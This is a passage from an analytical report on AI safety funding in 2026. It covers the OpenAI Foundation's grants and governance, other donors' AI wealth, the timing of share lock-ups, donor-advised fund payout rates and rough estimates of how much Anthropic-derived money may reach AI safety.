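Before this, the foundation was a very small grantmaker. In 2024 it made 22 grants worth $7.6 million. They included $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on superalignment (keeping AI systems under control once they are much more capable than people), according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). So about a quarter of that year's money went to AI safety.

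The foundation gave much more in 2025, about $41 million, but Manifund counts none of it as AI safety. Almost all of it went to 208 community nonprofits in a single $40.5 million round, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) describes. Their work includes technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans. The $41 million was about one dollar for every $4,000 the foundation held at the end of the year, though this comparison is a little unfair because the foundation had owned its stake for only two months by then.

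The foundation's giving has been much larger in 2026. By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网. If approving a grant counts as investing the money, the foundation kept its March promise about four months early. ClimateWorks counts money when it reaches the field, so under its rule only the several hundred million would count so far.

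AI resilience is one of several programmes sharing that $1 billion. The foundation announced a first $100 million for life sciences in April. In October it gave $50 million to 163 community organisations, local newsrooms and arts groups, all named in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The only total it has published for AI resilience is June's figure of more than $130 million, which is at least 13% of the $1 billion.

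OpenAI the company has made a $1 billion pledge that is separate from the foundation's. In September it promised subsidised access to its AI security tools, training and technical support for organisations such as water utilities and community banks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* describes this as a company initiative. It consists largely of discounts on OpenAI's products, so it adds nothing to the foundation's grants.

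### What AI resilience includes

Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs the AI resilience programme. He writes that the early OpenAI team thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The foundation still considers alignment central but now sees it as one part of a larger task. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, compares this task to the way societies made electricity safe, with insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national electrical code. The programme covers four areas:

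- **Bio-resilience** aims to prevent engineered pandemics. It includes keeping dangerous materials and expertise away from malicious actors, spotting outbreaks early, and better protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures.
- **Cyber-resilience** aims to protect important organisations that cannot afford strong defences against AI-assisted hacking. It also covers security problems that much more advanced AI might create.
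- **AI model safety** deals with whether AI systems are truthful, reliable and under human control. The foundation wants to support independent testing, industry standards and alignment research.
- **AI's impact on young people** covers research on how AI affects children's learning, development and relationships.

Only AI model safety counts entirely as AI safety in the strict sense, and research on children and AI mostly falls outside it. Biological and cyber defence are harder to classify. Stopping an AI model from helping someone design a pathogen is clearly AI safety, but cleaner indoor air is less clearly so because it would also protect people from seasonal flu.

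Manifund's $250 million estimate for 2026 is based on the whole resilience programme. If the programme's four areas received equal amounts and only model safety counted towards the field's total, the estimate would be about $63 million, and the 2026 total for all thirteen funders would fall by about 10%, from $1.85 billion to $1.66 billion. The equal split is only an illustration, since the foundation has not published a breakdown.

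The programme also has very few staff for the amount of money it handles. In November, Manifund found only three people the foundation had publicly named as working on AI resilience: Zaremba, Divya Siddarth and Dan Wattendorf, who became head of bio-resilience in July. There may be others, but the foundation described the team as "still small" in August. If three people gave away $250 million in a year, each would handle about $83 million. At Coefficient, 43 people work on AI-focused teams and expect to commit about $1 billion, or $23 million each.

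The foundation is hiring for 15 jobs, including a programme officer for AI model safety. It has no application process for AI safety groups, so its staff have to find grantees themselves. A team this small can give away hundreds of millions of dollars if it makes a few very large grants, but it would struggle to assess dozens of new organisations.

### No legal minimum payout

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, as Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains. The 5% minimum does not apply to it, because that rule covers private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company.

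Ellen Aprill, a senior scholar at UCLA who studies nonprofit law, concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. Some commentators had speculated that the recapitalization turned it into a private foundation. The speculation was reasonable, because public charities often rely on support from many donors, and OpenAI's nonprofit received just $4,433 in contributions in 2024.

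The OpenAI nonprofit's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 is also consistent with this, because it is a Form 990, which private foundations may not use. (Grantable labels it a 990-PF, the form for private foundations, apparently by mistake.) But the return covers a year before the recapitalization, so it cannot show the foundation's current status.

Without the 5% rule, the foundation's board can choose almost any pace of giving. It now gives about $1 billion a year, whereas 5% would be nearly $14 billion. Even that might not transform AI safety funding. If AI resilience received 13% of the $14 billion, it would get about $1.8 billion a year, roughly what the main AI safety funders together expect to give in 2026. Only part of that $1.8 billion would go to AI safety in the strict sense.

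### Independence from the company

The OpenAI Foundation's board decides how much it gives and to whom. In January 2026, all but one of its members also sat on the company's board. Critics doubt that such a board can put charity first when that conflicts with the company's interests. More than 60 organisations have joined a coalition, Eyes on OpenAI, to press for a more independent foundation. One of its leaders, Orson Aguilar, asked whether the foundation was real or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", referring to OpenAI's chief executive.

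Critics have a good precedent in California's nonprofit health insurers. When these became for-profit companies in the 1990s, their charitable wealth went to new foundations, such as the California Endowment, with boards separate from the companies. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle that OpenAI had abandoned this model. OpenAI's defenders can cite Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug company and funds research on a very large scale. But that foundation has an independent board and a long record of large, predictable grants.

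The coalition also wants the foundation to spread its investments beyond OpenAI, in case AI valuations collapse. Nearly everything the foundation owns now depends on OpenAI's share price. Selling a large part of its stake would make future grants more secure, but the foundation would gain less if OpenAI kept growing.

OpenAI argues that the close link helps the charity. Taylor argued in 2025 that the more the company succeeds, the more the foundation's stake will be worth and the more it can give. This has been true so far, since the stake has roughly doubled in value in a year. But critics are mainly concerned about who decides how to use the money, which this argument does not address. OpenAI did not respond to the Chronicle's questions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest, and they attached oversight conditions when they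 approved the recapitalization.

The OpenAI Foundation has a conflict of interest in funding AI safety, because its board also runs OpenAI. Some of the field's most useful groups test OpenAI's models, investigate its accidents or campaign for laws that would restrict it. The board may be reluctant to fund that work, or may prefer research that helps the company release better products.

The evidence on how OpenAI treats its critics is mixed. PICO California, a community organising network in the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, received $450,000 from the foundation, with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities, and planned to stay in the coalition. But OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits, including coalition members, in its legal fight with Elon Musk, asking for their internal communications and looking for links to Musk. Robert Ross, who served on a commission OpenAI set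 up to advise on its philanthropy, called the subpoenas "distressing".

A list of the AI resilience grants would be better evidence, because it would show whether the foundation funds groups that scrutinise OpenAI. The foundation had still not published one by November.

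## Which other AI fortunes could add to AI safety giving?

Some of AI safety's oldest donors invested early in Anthropic and still own shares outside the three charitable blocks. Other people have become much richer from Nvidia, SpaceX, Google and OpenAI, but most of them have given little or nothing to AI safety. Together, the two groups might add roughly $200 million a year, which would barely change the gap with climate giving.

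### Donors who already fund AI safety

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of today's AI safety money, and most of their wealth comes from Facebook. In November 2025 Moskovitz was personally worth about $11 billion, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, held roughly another $10 billion, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have a stake in Anthropic because Moskovitz invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021. In early 2025 the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. They own no part of OpenAI, though their foundation gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017.

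Forbes India valued the Anthropic stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025. Its value on 4 December 2026 depends on which share price lay behind that estimate:

- At the September 2025 price of $14.10, the stake would be about 35 million shares, worth $4.5 billion on 4 December.
- At $25.91, the price investors paid in February 2026, it would be about 19 million shares, worth $2.4 billion.

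Both figures assume that the vehicle has sold nothing. Even the higher one is less than a fifth of the couple's wealth, so they could keep giving if Anthropic's shares collapsed. A wider fall in technology shares would hurt them more. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. That seems right about the money the field expects to receive, but much less so about its current funding.

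Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. He does not appear to have disclosed the size of his stake, so it is hard to tell how much of his wealth depends on AI. So far, his main giving has not risen with Anthropic's value. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3 million of grants in 2025, when he was its only funder, and he is paying for $34.1 million of its main 2026 round, according to Manifund. The fund's total grew only because Moskovitz joined as a funder.

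Tallinn has made other promises this year. He offered $10 million to the first Lightcone Commons round if other donors put in as much. He will also put $5 million to $10 million towards a prize for starting security inspections between AI labs. With these, his total would be around $50 million. (His fund also planned a climate round of $2 million to $4 million, so the two causes do occasionally share a donor.)

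Macroscopic, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, also invested in the 2021 round. That investment may help explain how it could more than triple its giving this year.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also invested in the round. Schmidt Sciences, which he funds with his wife Wendy, divided its 2025 AI safety money among 27 research projects. Most of its AI work has other aims, including faster progress in AI. The head of its safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. By 1 November, Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners from its three 2026 calls for safety proposals.

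Jan Beckers, a German technology investor who founded BIT Capital, promised €50 million in September 2026. He will spread it over three to seven years, which is roughly €7 million to €17 million a year. His wealth presumably rises and falls with technology shares in general.

### Rich people who could fund it

Elon Musk has by far the largest fortune in this group. SpaceX bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and went public in June. Musk owns about 38% of SpaceX, including stock options, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk philanthropy*. *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week* (Tronco, 2026) cites a Forbes estimate that his total wealth was $812 billion on 21 November.

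The Musk Foundation has about $16 billion and gave away nearly $400 million in 2025. More than $310 million of that went to The Foundation, a nonprofit Musk set up to run a school in Texas. Another $20 million went to a donor-advised fund he advises, and about $15 million to two organisations in the Memphis area, where xAI has data centres. That leaves less than $55 million for everything else, including any direct grants to AI safety, which probably totalled far less.

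Elon Musk's foundation names AI safety as one of its causes on its website, but The Economist's *Elon Musk's foundation is opaque, miserly and self-serving* reports no discernible strategy in its tax filings from July 2020 to the end of 2024. None of its ten largest recipients in 2024, listed in Avaz's *Mask je u 2024. donirao 474 miliona dolara*, was an AI safety group, but one was the X Prize Foundation, which received $5.4 million for a carbon removal prize. Musk helped fund early AI safety research with a $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

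Musk can promise very large sums when an idea appeals to him. In October he said he would give one SpaceX share to every child in America next year. That could cost more than $11 billion, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). At that size, the gift would be close to ClimateWorks' lower estimate for a year of climate giving, but none of it would go to AI safety.

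*Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that SpaceX's listing also made roughly 400 current and former employees worth more than $100 million each. Together they must own at least $40 billion of stock. Many of them worked on rockets rather than AI, and there is no sign yet that they are particularly interested in AI safety.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori have a foundation that held $9.1 billion at the end of 2024. It gave $126 million in grants that year, about 1.4% of its year-end assets, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). Roughly two thirds went to a donor-advised fund, so the final recipients of that money are unknown. The named grants went to Oregon State University and two mental health charities.

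Money from Google fortunes has gone to Coefficient Giving, but mostly for causes other than AI safety. Lucy Southworth, the wife of Google co-founder Larry Page, was among the billionaires who helped start Coefficient's funds for reducing lead exposure and for economic growth.

Sam Altman's wealth comes largely from investments in start-ups other than OpenAI. His best-known philanthropic project is a study of unconditional cash payments, to which he contributed $14 million.

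Donations from OpenAI's other staff are much harder to trace because individual gifts rarely become public. Manifund gives "regrantors", people with good contacts in the field, a budget to give away as they see fit. Many of its best regrantors have worked at AI labs, and until recently they had little cash of their own. According to *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund now wants them to fund part of their own budgets. This source of giving could grow, but Manifund is still one of the smallest funders on its own list.

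### Why donated computing is different from a grant

In October 2026, Nvidia pledged $250 million to British researchers, entirely in computing time. This looks like the largest new commitment to AI safety from this group. Nvidia will provide $50 million worth a year for five years, through cloud companies in Britain that use its chips.

Researchers can use computing time to train and test AI models, but not to pay salaries or rent. A policy group would have almost no use for it. Even a technical group needs enough staff to design and run the experiments, and many AI safety groups are short of experienced people.

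The $250 million is also Nvidia's own valuation. Nvidia makes the chips, so the gift probably costs the company less than researchers would pay to rent the same computing power. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in Britain. In September 2025, the company and its partners announced up to £11 billion of investment in data centres there (NVIDIA, 2025), and researchers who get used to Nvidia's hardware are likely to keep using it.

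Some of the work may not be strictly AI safety. Most of the computing time is for Britain's wider AI safety and security community, but part is for three university programmes with broader aims. One, led by University College London, explores new open-source designs for AI systems.

Donated computing power is still useful. Experiments on large models need a lot of it, and for a group that would have bought it anyway, the gift is nearly as good as cash because the group can spend the savings on staff.

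The Huangs have made similar gifts with their own money, buying computing time from CoreWeave, a cloud company that uses Nvidia's chips, and donating it to universities and nonprofits for scientific and AI research. By mid-May these gifts were worth $108.3 million. Unlike Nvidia, the couple paid for the time, though some of the money may have gone back to Nvidia through CoreWeave's chip purchases.

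Nvidia's pledge would not count towards the comparison with climate giving in any case, because it is corporate money.

### Has AI safety attracted many new donors?

In July, Manifund's bulletin observed that every big AI safety funder except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Although AI had become much more prominent, donors new to the cause had not yet given much money.

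The bulletin's November figures mostly support this. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation, the listed funders expect to give about $1.6 billion in 2026. Four organisations account for 85% of that: Coefficient Giving, which has funded AI safety since 2015, and Longview, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all of which started in 2018 or 2019.

Several announcements from the autumn look like counter-examples, but most are small or come from people who were already involved:

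- **Beckers** made his €50 million commitment on 14 September, but his foundation has supported AI safety groups since 2023.
- **Mercor**, a company that sells AI training data, announced a $5 million safety research fund the next day. It does seem to be a new funder, though a small one.
- **Nvidia** is new at this scale, but it is giving computing time.

The Astralis Foundation is a better counter-example. Its donors come from several countries, and it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. By August 2026 it had raised more than $60 million that year, and it wants to grant $100 million in 2027. It does not publish a full list of donors, so some of them may have funded AI safety before.

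New donors may also be giving through existing organisations. Longview hoped to move more than three times as much money this year as last, and some of that increase could easily come from rich individuals who have only recently become interested in AI safety. The observation is therefore well supported for organisations but less certain for the individuals who give through them.

Donors may also not give the money they announce. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found that the foundation did not seem to have given this money, and the foundation has since removed the figure from its website.

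### A rough estimate of what these fortunes could add

The table estimates how much more these donors could give each year, beyond what they already plan for 2026. The assumptions are only illustrations.

| Source | Assumption | Extra giving a year, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | They spend $2.4–4.5 billion over ten years, half of it on AI safety | 120–225 |
| Tallinn, Macroscopic, Schmidt and Beckers | Their giving stays level or doubles | 0–180 |
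| The Musk and Huang foundations | They give AI safety nothing, or pay out 5% of their assets and give it a tenth of that | 0–125 |
| SpaceX's 400 richest current and former staff | They give AI safety nothing, or donate 1% of $40 billion a year and give it a tenth of that | 0–40 |
| Total | | 120–570 |

These fortunes seem most likely to add about $200 million a year. The top of the range would require Musk, the Huangs and hundreds of SpaceX employees to take up a cause that few of them have supported. Even the bottom could be too high, because Moskovitz and Tuna might use their Anthropic money to maintain Coefficient's current giving rather than increase it. The table leaves out OpenAI's staff and Google's founders because there is too little evidence to estimate what they would give.

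Even $570 million would cover only 3% to 6% of the annual gap between climate and AI safety giving. Musk is the only person here who could make the estimate badly wrong. If he gave 1% of his fortune to AI safety each year, he would give about $8 billion annually, more than four times what all the main funders expect to give in 2026. His giving so far suggests this is very unlikely.

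## How soon does paper wealth become grants?

Very little of the new AI wealth is likely to reach charities before the middle of 2027. Many of Anthropic's employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and its founders may have to wait until that November to give away most of theirs. After that, the pace will depend mainly on the donors, because most of the giving vehicles they are likely to use have no legal deadline for making grants.

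### From a locked share to a grant

Suppose an early Anthropic employee has pledged one share to charity. Before the money becomes a grant, the lock-up has to end, the employee has to transfer the share, the new owner has to sell it, and someone has to decide which charity gets the money. Any of these steps can cause a delay.

A lock-up stops insiders from selling large numbers of shares right after a listing. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists them from the prospectus. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* gives the rules for employees.

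| Date | What Anthropic's shareholders may do |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Employees may sell 10% of their shares |
| Early 2027, after the annual results | Employees may sell another 35% |
| 17 May 2027 at the latest | The lock-up ends for most holders, and founders may transfer up to 29% of their shares |
| 18 November 2027 at the latest | The founders' lock-up ends |

(The last two dates are 180 and 365 days after the prospectus. They could move forward if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter or third-quarter results for 2027 before then.)

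Once employees have used the two early windows, selling takes longer. Most will need a trading plan, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance. They can set one up only in a five-day window around each quarterly results announcement, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. An employee who sets up a plan in early May could not sell until July. These rules may matter less to employees who donate shares instead of cash, since the charity would then sell them.

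Many employees will probably give their shares to a donor-advised fund, and Anthropic works with fund providers such as Daffy. The company then adds matching shares, which took about two months for gifts made in August 2026. At the 4 December price of $126, one share from an early employee becomes $504 for charity after the match.

About 1.6 billion Anthropic shares could become eligible for sale by 2 February 2027, more than the company and its shareholders sold in the listing. The prospectus warns that large sales, or even the expectation of them, could push the price down. But up to 316 million shares became eligible on the first day of trading, and the price still reached a new high two weeks later.

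The Public Benefit Fund may find it harder to sell its shares than individual donors do. Its 847 million shares equal about three quarters of the number sold in the listing. In October it was still unclear how the fund would turn them into cash, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*.

The last step, choosing a grant, has no fixed length. In November, Anthropic pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, for local nonprofits through 2027. Canelakes reports that the first grants came to $500,000, or 1% of the pledge. First grants can therefore be much smaller than the amount pledged, though this pace isn't surprisingly slow for a pledge that was only a few weeks old.

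The founders could give a lot before their lock-up ends. The 29% they may transfer by May comes to about 490 million shares, worth $62 billion at the 4 December price. That is more than a third of what they have pledged. They could instead keep the shares, or sell them and keep the money.

Some people at Anthropic already have cash to give. In 2025 the company offered to buy up to 20% of the shares held by staff with at least two years' service, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A larger sale followed in early 2026. The US Treasury secretary said at least one founder planned to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children, within weeks of the listing.

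### Tax breaks for giving shares

American tax law gives employees a strong reason to donate shares, but very little reason to hurry the resulting grants. An employee who sells $1 million of shares that cost her almost nothing and that she has held for more than a year could owe about $238,000 in federal tax on the gain, leaving $762,000 to donate. If she instead gives the shares to a donor-advised fund, the fund can sell them without paying that tax and keep the full $1 million.

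She can also claim a tax deduction for the value of the shares as soon as the fund receives them, even if no working charity gets anything for ten years. She gets no further deduction for recommending a grant, and the money can grow tax-free in the account, so she loses no tax benefit by waiting.

The limit on tax deductions can also slow the gifts themselves. A donor can generally deduct gifts of shares worth up to 30% of her income in one year and carry the rest forward for up to five more years. Someone with a very large block of shares may therefore prefer to donate it over several years.

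### Payout rates

Private foundations must pay out at least 5% of their investment assets each year, and some of their running costs count towards that. Donor-advised funds have no minimum, but on average they pay out about 25% a year, which makes them look much faster than foundations.

The average doesn't show how widely accounts differ. Suppose ten donors each have $10 million in an account. Two give away everything, one gives away half, and seven give nothing. Together they have paid out $25 million of their $100 million, or 25%, although most of them made no grants.

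Payout rates also seem to vary a lot among real accounts. The median is only 9%, according to research cited in *How America's Most Generous Philanthropists Are Giving Big* (Sakaue, Lewis-LaMonica and colleagues, 2024), a study by the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan. Many donors grant money soon after paying it in, which raises the average. An Anthropic employee who makes one enormous gift, with no plan for spending it, may behave quite differently.

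The table shows what each rate would mean for a pool of $10 billion. The last column assumes no new gifts and no investment growth.

| Type of pool | Legal minimum | Payout a year | First-year grants from $10 billion | Years to grant half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-advised funds, average | None | About 25% | $2.5 billion | 2.4 |
| Donor-advised funds, median | None | 9% | $900 million | 7 |
| Private foundation paying the minimum | 5% | 5% | $500 million | 14 |
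| OpenAI Foundation in 2026 | None | Under 0.4% | Under $40 million | Over 170 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None | Not announced | Unknown | Unknown |

For the early employee's $504, the difference between the average and the median is $126 or $45 in the first year.

Even the 5% rule is weaker than it looks, because gifts to donor-advised funds, like those from the Huangs' foundation, count towards it. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has no minimum payout and, as an LLC, doesn't have to report its giving publicly, so outsiders may struggle to tell how much it has spent unless Anthropic publishes the figures.

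### Do rich donors keep their pledges?

Most very rich donors give away their money slowly, including many who have promised to give nearly all of it. Sakaue and colleagues looked at the 25 Americans on Forbes' 2024 list of top givers. 60% had signalled that they would give away all or nearly all of their wealth, but the 25 together had given only 16% of their current wealth, and three had given more than half of theirs.

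That 16% slightly understates these donors' generosity, because it compares past gifts with fortunes that have since grown. If someone gives away half of a $10 billion fortune and the other half grows to $25 billion, her gifts equal only 20% of her current wealth. But these donors are also the most generous in the country, and rich people in general give much less. American families with more than $500 million gave away 1.2% to 1.3% of their assets in 2023. The S&P 500 returned an average of more than 9% a year over the previous 20 years, so a family that gives away just over 1% a year will usually keep getting richer.

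If Anthropic's founders gave at the same rate, they would donate about $2.7 billion a year from holdings worth $212 billion. Giving away 80% of those holdings would take more than 60 years, even if the shares never rose again.

The Giving Pledge is limited evidence about how soon billionaires will give, because signatories can wait until they die. More than 240 billionaires had signed it by 2024. Critics say most of them have given little so far, but that does not necessarily break the pledge. The Anthropic founders' pledge has no deadline either, so they could also keep it while giving almost nothing this decade.

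Giving away a large fortune quickly is also hard. Sakaue and colleagues found 52 American foundations that had spent all their assets or publicly committed to doing so. About 60% had finished, with a median timeline of ten years. But the median foundation had only about $63 million when it decided to spend everything, and the founders' pledge is more than 2,000 times larger. Among the 50 largest American foundations, only the Gates Foundation had publicly committed to spending all its assets.

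People who study philanthropy mostly expect the Anthropic money to arrive, but late. Like Soskis, David Callahan, the founder of the news site Inside Philanthropy, is unimpressed by the usual pace of giving. He says that very rich people often give modestly or not at all at first, partly because they are busy. But he told Transformer, for *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that he expects the founders to follow through eventually. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who criticizes effective altruism (the movement that tries to do the most good per dollar), also trusts Anthropic's employees to keep most of their pledges.

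### Why AI donors might move faster

AI donors might give faster than earlier technology billionaires because many of them expect AI to change the world within a few years, after which money spent on safety could come too late to matter. Adam Nash, chief executive of Daffy, which runs donor-advised funds, told the Associated Press (via KSL) that people working in AI can already see its effects and are giving now. His business gives him an interest in sounding optimistic, but the employees' gifts in August support his claim.

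One donor with a large donor-advised fund built a simple model of this choice in *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*. It assumes that money will stop mattering after the "singularity", a point at which AI transforms the world almost beyond recognition, and that the donor wants to give the same amount every year until then. A donor who was sure of having five years left would give 20% of the starting money each year, and one who was sure of having 20 years would give 5%. Since real donors don't know when the singularity will come, they have to weigh running out too early against leaving money unspent.

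The same belief can also be a reason to wait. Someone who expects AI to become far more powerful will probably expect Anthropic's shares to rise too, and can argue that a later gift would be larger. Before the listing, would-be buyers reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell. Some donors may also want to save their money for a critical period when AI is close to overtaking people. The founders also have little time to choose grants, because they are running the company through what they think are its most important years.

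These donors will probably give faster than most billionaires, but not all at once. Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg started their philanthropy around the time of Facebook's listing, much earlier in their careers than most technology founders before them. But even Moskovitz, who is among the more committed donors of his generation, still has most of his fortune 14 years later.

### What if AI shares fall?

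Nearly all of the new money depends on the value of AI companies. The three blocks of Anthropic shares and the OpenAI Foundation's stake were worth about $650 billion in early December. If AI valuations halved, any donor who gives a fixed percentage of that wealth each year would give half as much. Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook wealth would probably fall too, but by less.

The two companies' values don't always move together. They compete for the same customers, so one could gain if the other launched a disappointing model. Anthropic's shares can also move against the wider market. On 23 November they fell 1.4%, while the Nasdaq rose roughly 6% after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. But both companies would lose value if customers cut their spending on AI, or if investors decided that AI's computing costs were too high.

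A serious AI accident could also lower the value of both companies just when safety work became more urgent. Having several donors normally makes a charity's funding safer, but much less so if they all own AI shares.

The best protection against a crash is to sell early, even if the grants come later. An employee who puts shares into a donor-advised fund can ask it to sell them straight away and keep the proceeds in cash or a wide mix of investments. The account could then keep making grants through a crash. But it would miss any further rise in the shares, so donors who believe in Anthropic may resist.

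### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety groups lost a major funder when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had launched the FTX Future Fund that February to support work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, but its staff resigned that November. Some groups never received promised grants, and some that had been paid faced demands to return the money. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

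Anthropic's employees are in a different legal position from FTX's donors. FTX had misused its customers' money, so its bankruptcy administrators tried to recover gifts as well as other assets. Anthropic's employees received their shares as pay, and the company earns large revenues from a real product. Jeff Kaufman, who leads disease detection work at the nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back the employees' donations even if the AI industry collapsed.

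That protects money a charity has already received, but not money it has only been promised. If a donor's shares collapsed in the second year of a three-year pledge, a group that had hired 20 people because of the pledge could still have to lay them off, a result much like that of 2022.

### Should other donors give now?

Kaufman also thinks the expected Anthropic money is a reason for other donors to give sooner. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, a post from December 2025, he imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would make up 9% of its income this year but only 1% next year. The early money could also help the charity hire and train people in time to use the larger sums well.

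He normally gives away half his income and was considering drawing on his savings to give more. He regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, before Coefficient Giving began to fund it.

Some readers doubted that so much money would come. One expected many newly rich employees to become more selfish and find reasons to keep their shares. A sceptic in a similar discussion guessed that Anthropic's staff would donate only $250 million to $1 billion in total. The August gifts and the company match alone had already exceeded that estimate.

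One reader doubted the timing and put the chance that Anthropic would list by the end of 2028 at 30%, but it listed less than a year after Kaufman's post. Another argued that big funders would also expect the money and spend more before it arrived, making the jump in funding smaller. This objection looks stronger for AI safety, where established donors account for most of the sharp rise in giving planned for 2026. Extra money therefore achieved less in 2026 than it would have in 2025, even though most of the Anthropic money had not arrived.

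Kaufman's argument is also weaker for people who own Anthropic shares. In 2025, Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested a way for employees to donate before they could sell. An outside donor would give cash to a charity immediately and take over the employee's financial interest in some shares. In its example, an employee wants to give $100,000 to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Shares worth $100,000 at the March 2025 price would have been worth about $2.2 million on 4 December 2026, and the outside donor would have received the gain. MATS would have had the $100,000 almost two years earlier, but it would have needed to use the money extraordinarily well to make up for the lost gain.

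## How much of the money will go to AI safety?

Perhaps 15% of the charitable money from Anthropic will go to AI safety in the strict sense, though anything from 5% to 37% seems plausible. The estimate is rough because few donors have said what they will fund. Employees seem most likely to choose AI safety. The founders talk more about inequality and disease, and the company has so far committed its charitable money to jobs, training and local causes.

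### Anthropic's ties to effective altruism

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar, mostly fund global health, animal welfare and efforts to prevent catastrophes, including those AI could cause. AI safety already depends heavily on effective altruism, since Coefficient Giving grew out of the movement.

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient and GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, mainly in global health. He now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

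The movement's influence on early staff matters most, because they have the most to give. With the match, they account for more than three quarters of the employee money. If many of them are effective altruists, a fairly small group could decide where most of that money goes.

It is hard to tell how many of them are. The usual evidence is the pledge run by Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) counts at least 50 current and former Anthropic staff among its members. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* cites a Financial Times count of more than 60. Even if all 60 still worked there, they would be about 1% of the workforce. But they include founders and other early employees, so they probably own much more than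 1% of the staff's shares.

The pledge also leaves the choice of cause largely to the member. Giving What We Can grew out of the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor, and a member can fulfill the pledge by funding only malaria nets.

### What employees might fund

Employees' gifts in August would be the best evidence of their preferences, but the split between causes isn't public. Takvim reports that in recent months some employees have hosted charities at Anthropic's San Francisco offices while they plan their giving. It says the early team wants to use its wealth to reduce existential risks from AI, but also lists animal welfare among the staff's more prominent interests.

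A writer who advises donors guessed in March 2026 that about 30% of the money would go to longtermist causes. The writer guessed how much of Anthropic different groups owned and how likely each was to donate, and from this estimated that about 10% of the company would go to longtermist causes, or $100 billion if Anthropic were worth $1 trillion. The writer put little effort into the numbers, did not check them, and warned that they might be totally wrong.

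Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the distant future is one of the most important things people can do now. It only partly overlaps with AI safety. Longtermists also fund work on pandemics, and some fund research on how to make the future go well if AI turns out to be safe. Plenty of people care about AI safety without being longtermists, because they think a disaster could happen within their own lifetimes.

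Coefficient has committed about $1 billion to AI safety this year and a little over $150 million to biosecurity, so AI safety gets about 87% of its money for the two causes. If the 30% is divided the same way, AI safety's share would be roughly 26%.

A later guess, made before the listing, was that 17% of the founders' shares and 14% of the staff's would go to AI safety work that the author considers good. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares, and the author assumed that staff had pledged 65% of theirs, so about a fifth of the money pledged by each group would go to such work. These figures already allow for some donors not keeping their pledges and some money going to weaker projects, so AI safety's share of the money actually given would be higher.

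But the author seems to have greatly overestimated how much the staff had pledged. If staff owned 24% of Anthropic, as the author assumed, and had pledged 65% of that, their pledges would equal nearly 16% of the company. The figures in Anthropic's S-1 imply less than 5%, even with the match included. The one-fifth figure might still be about right, but the guess is a poor guide to the total amount.

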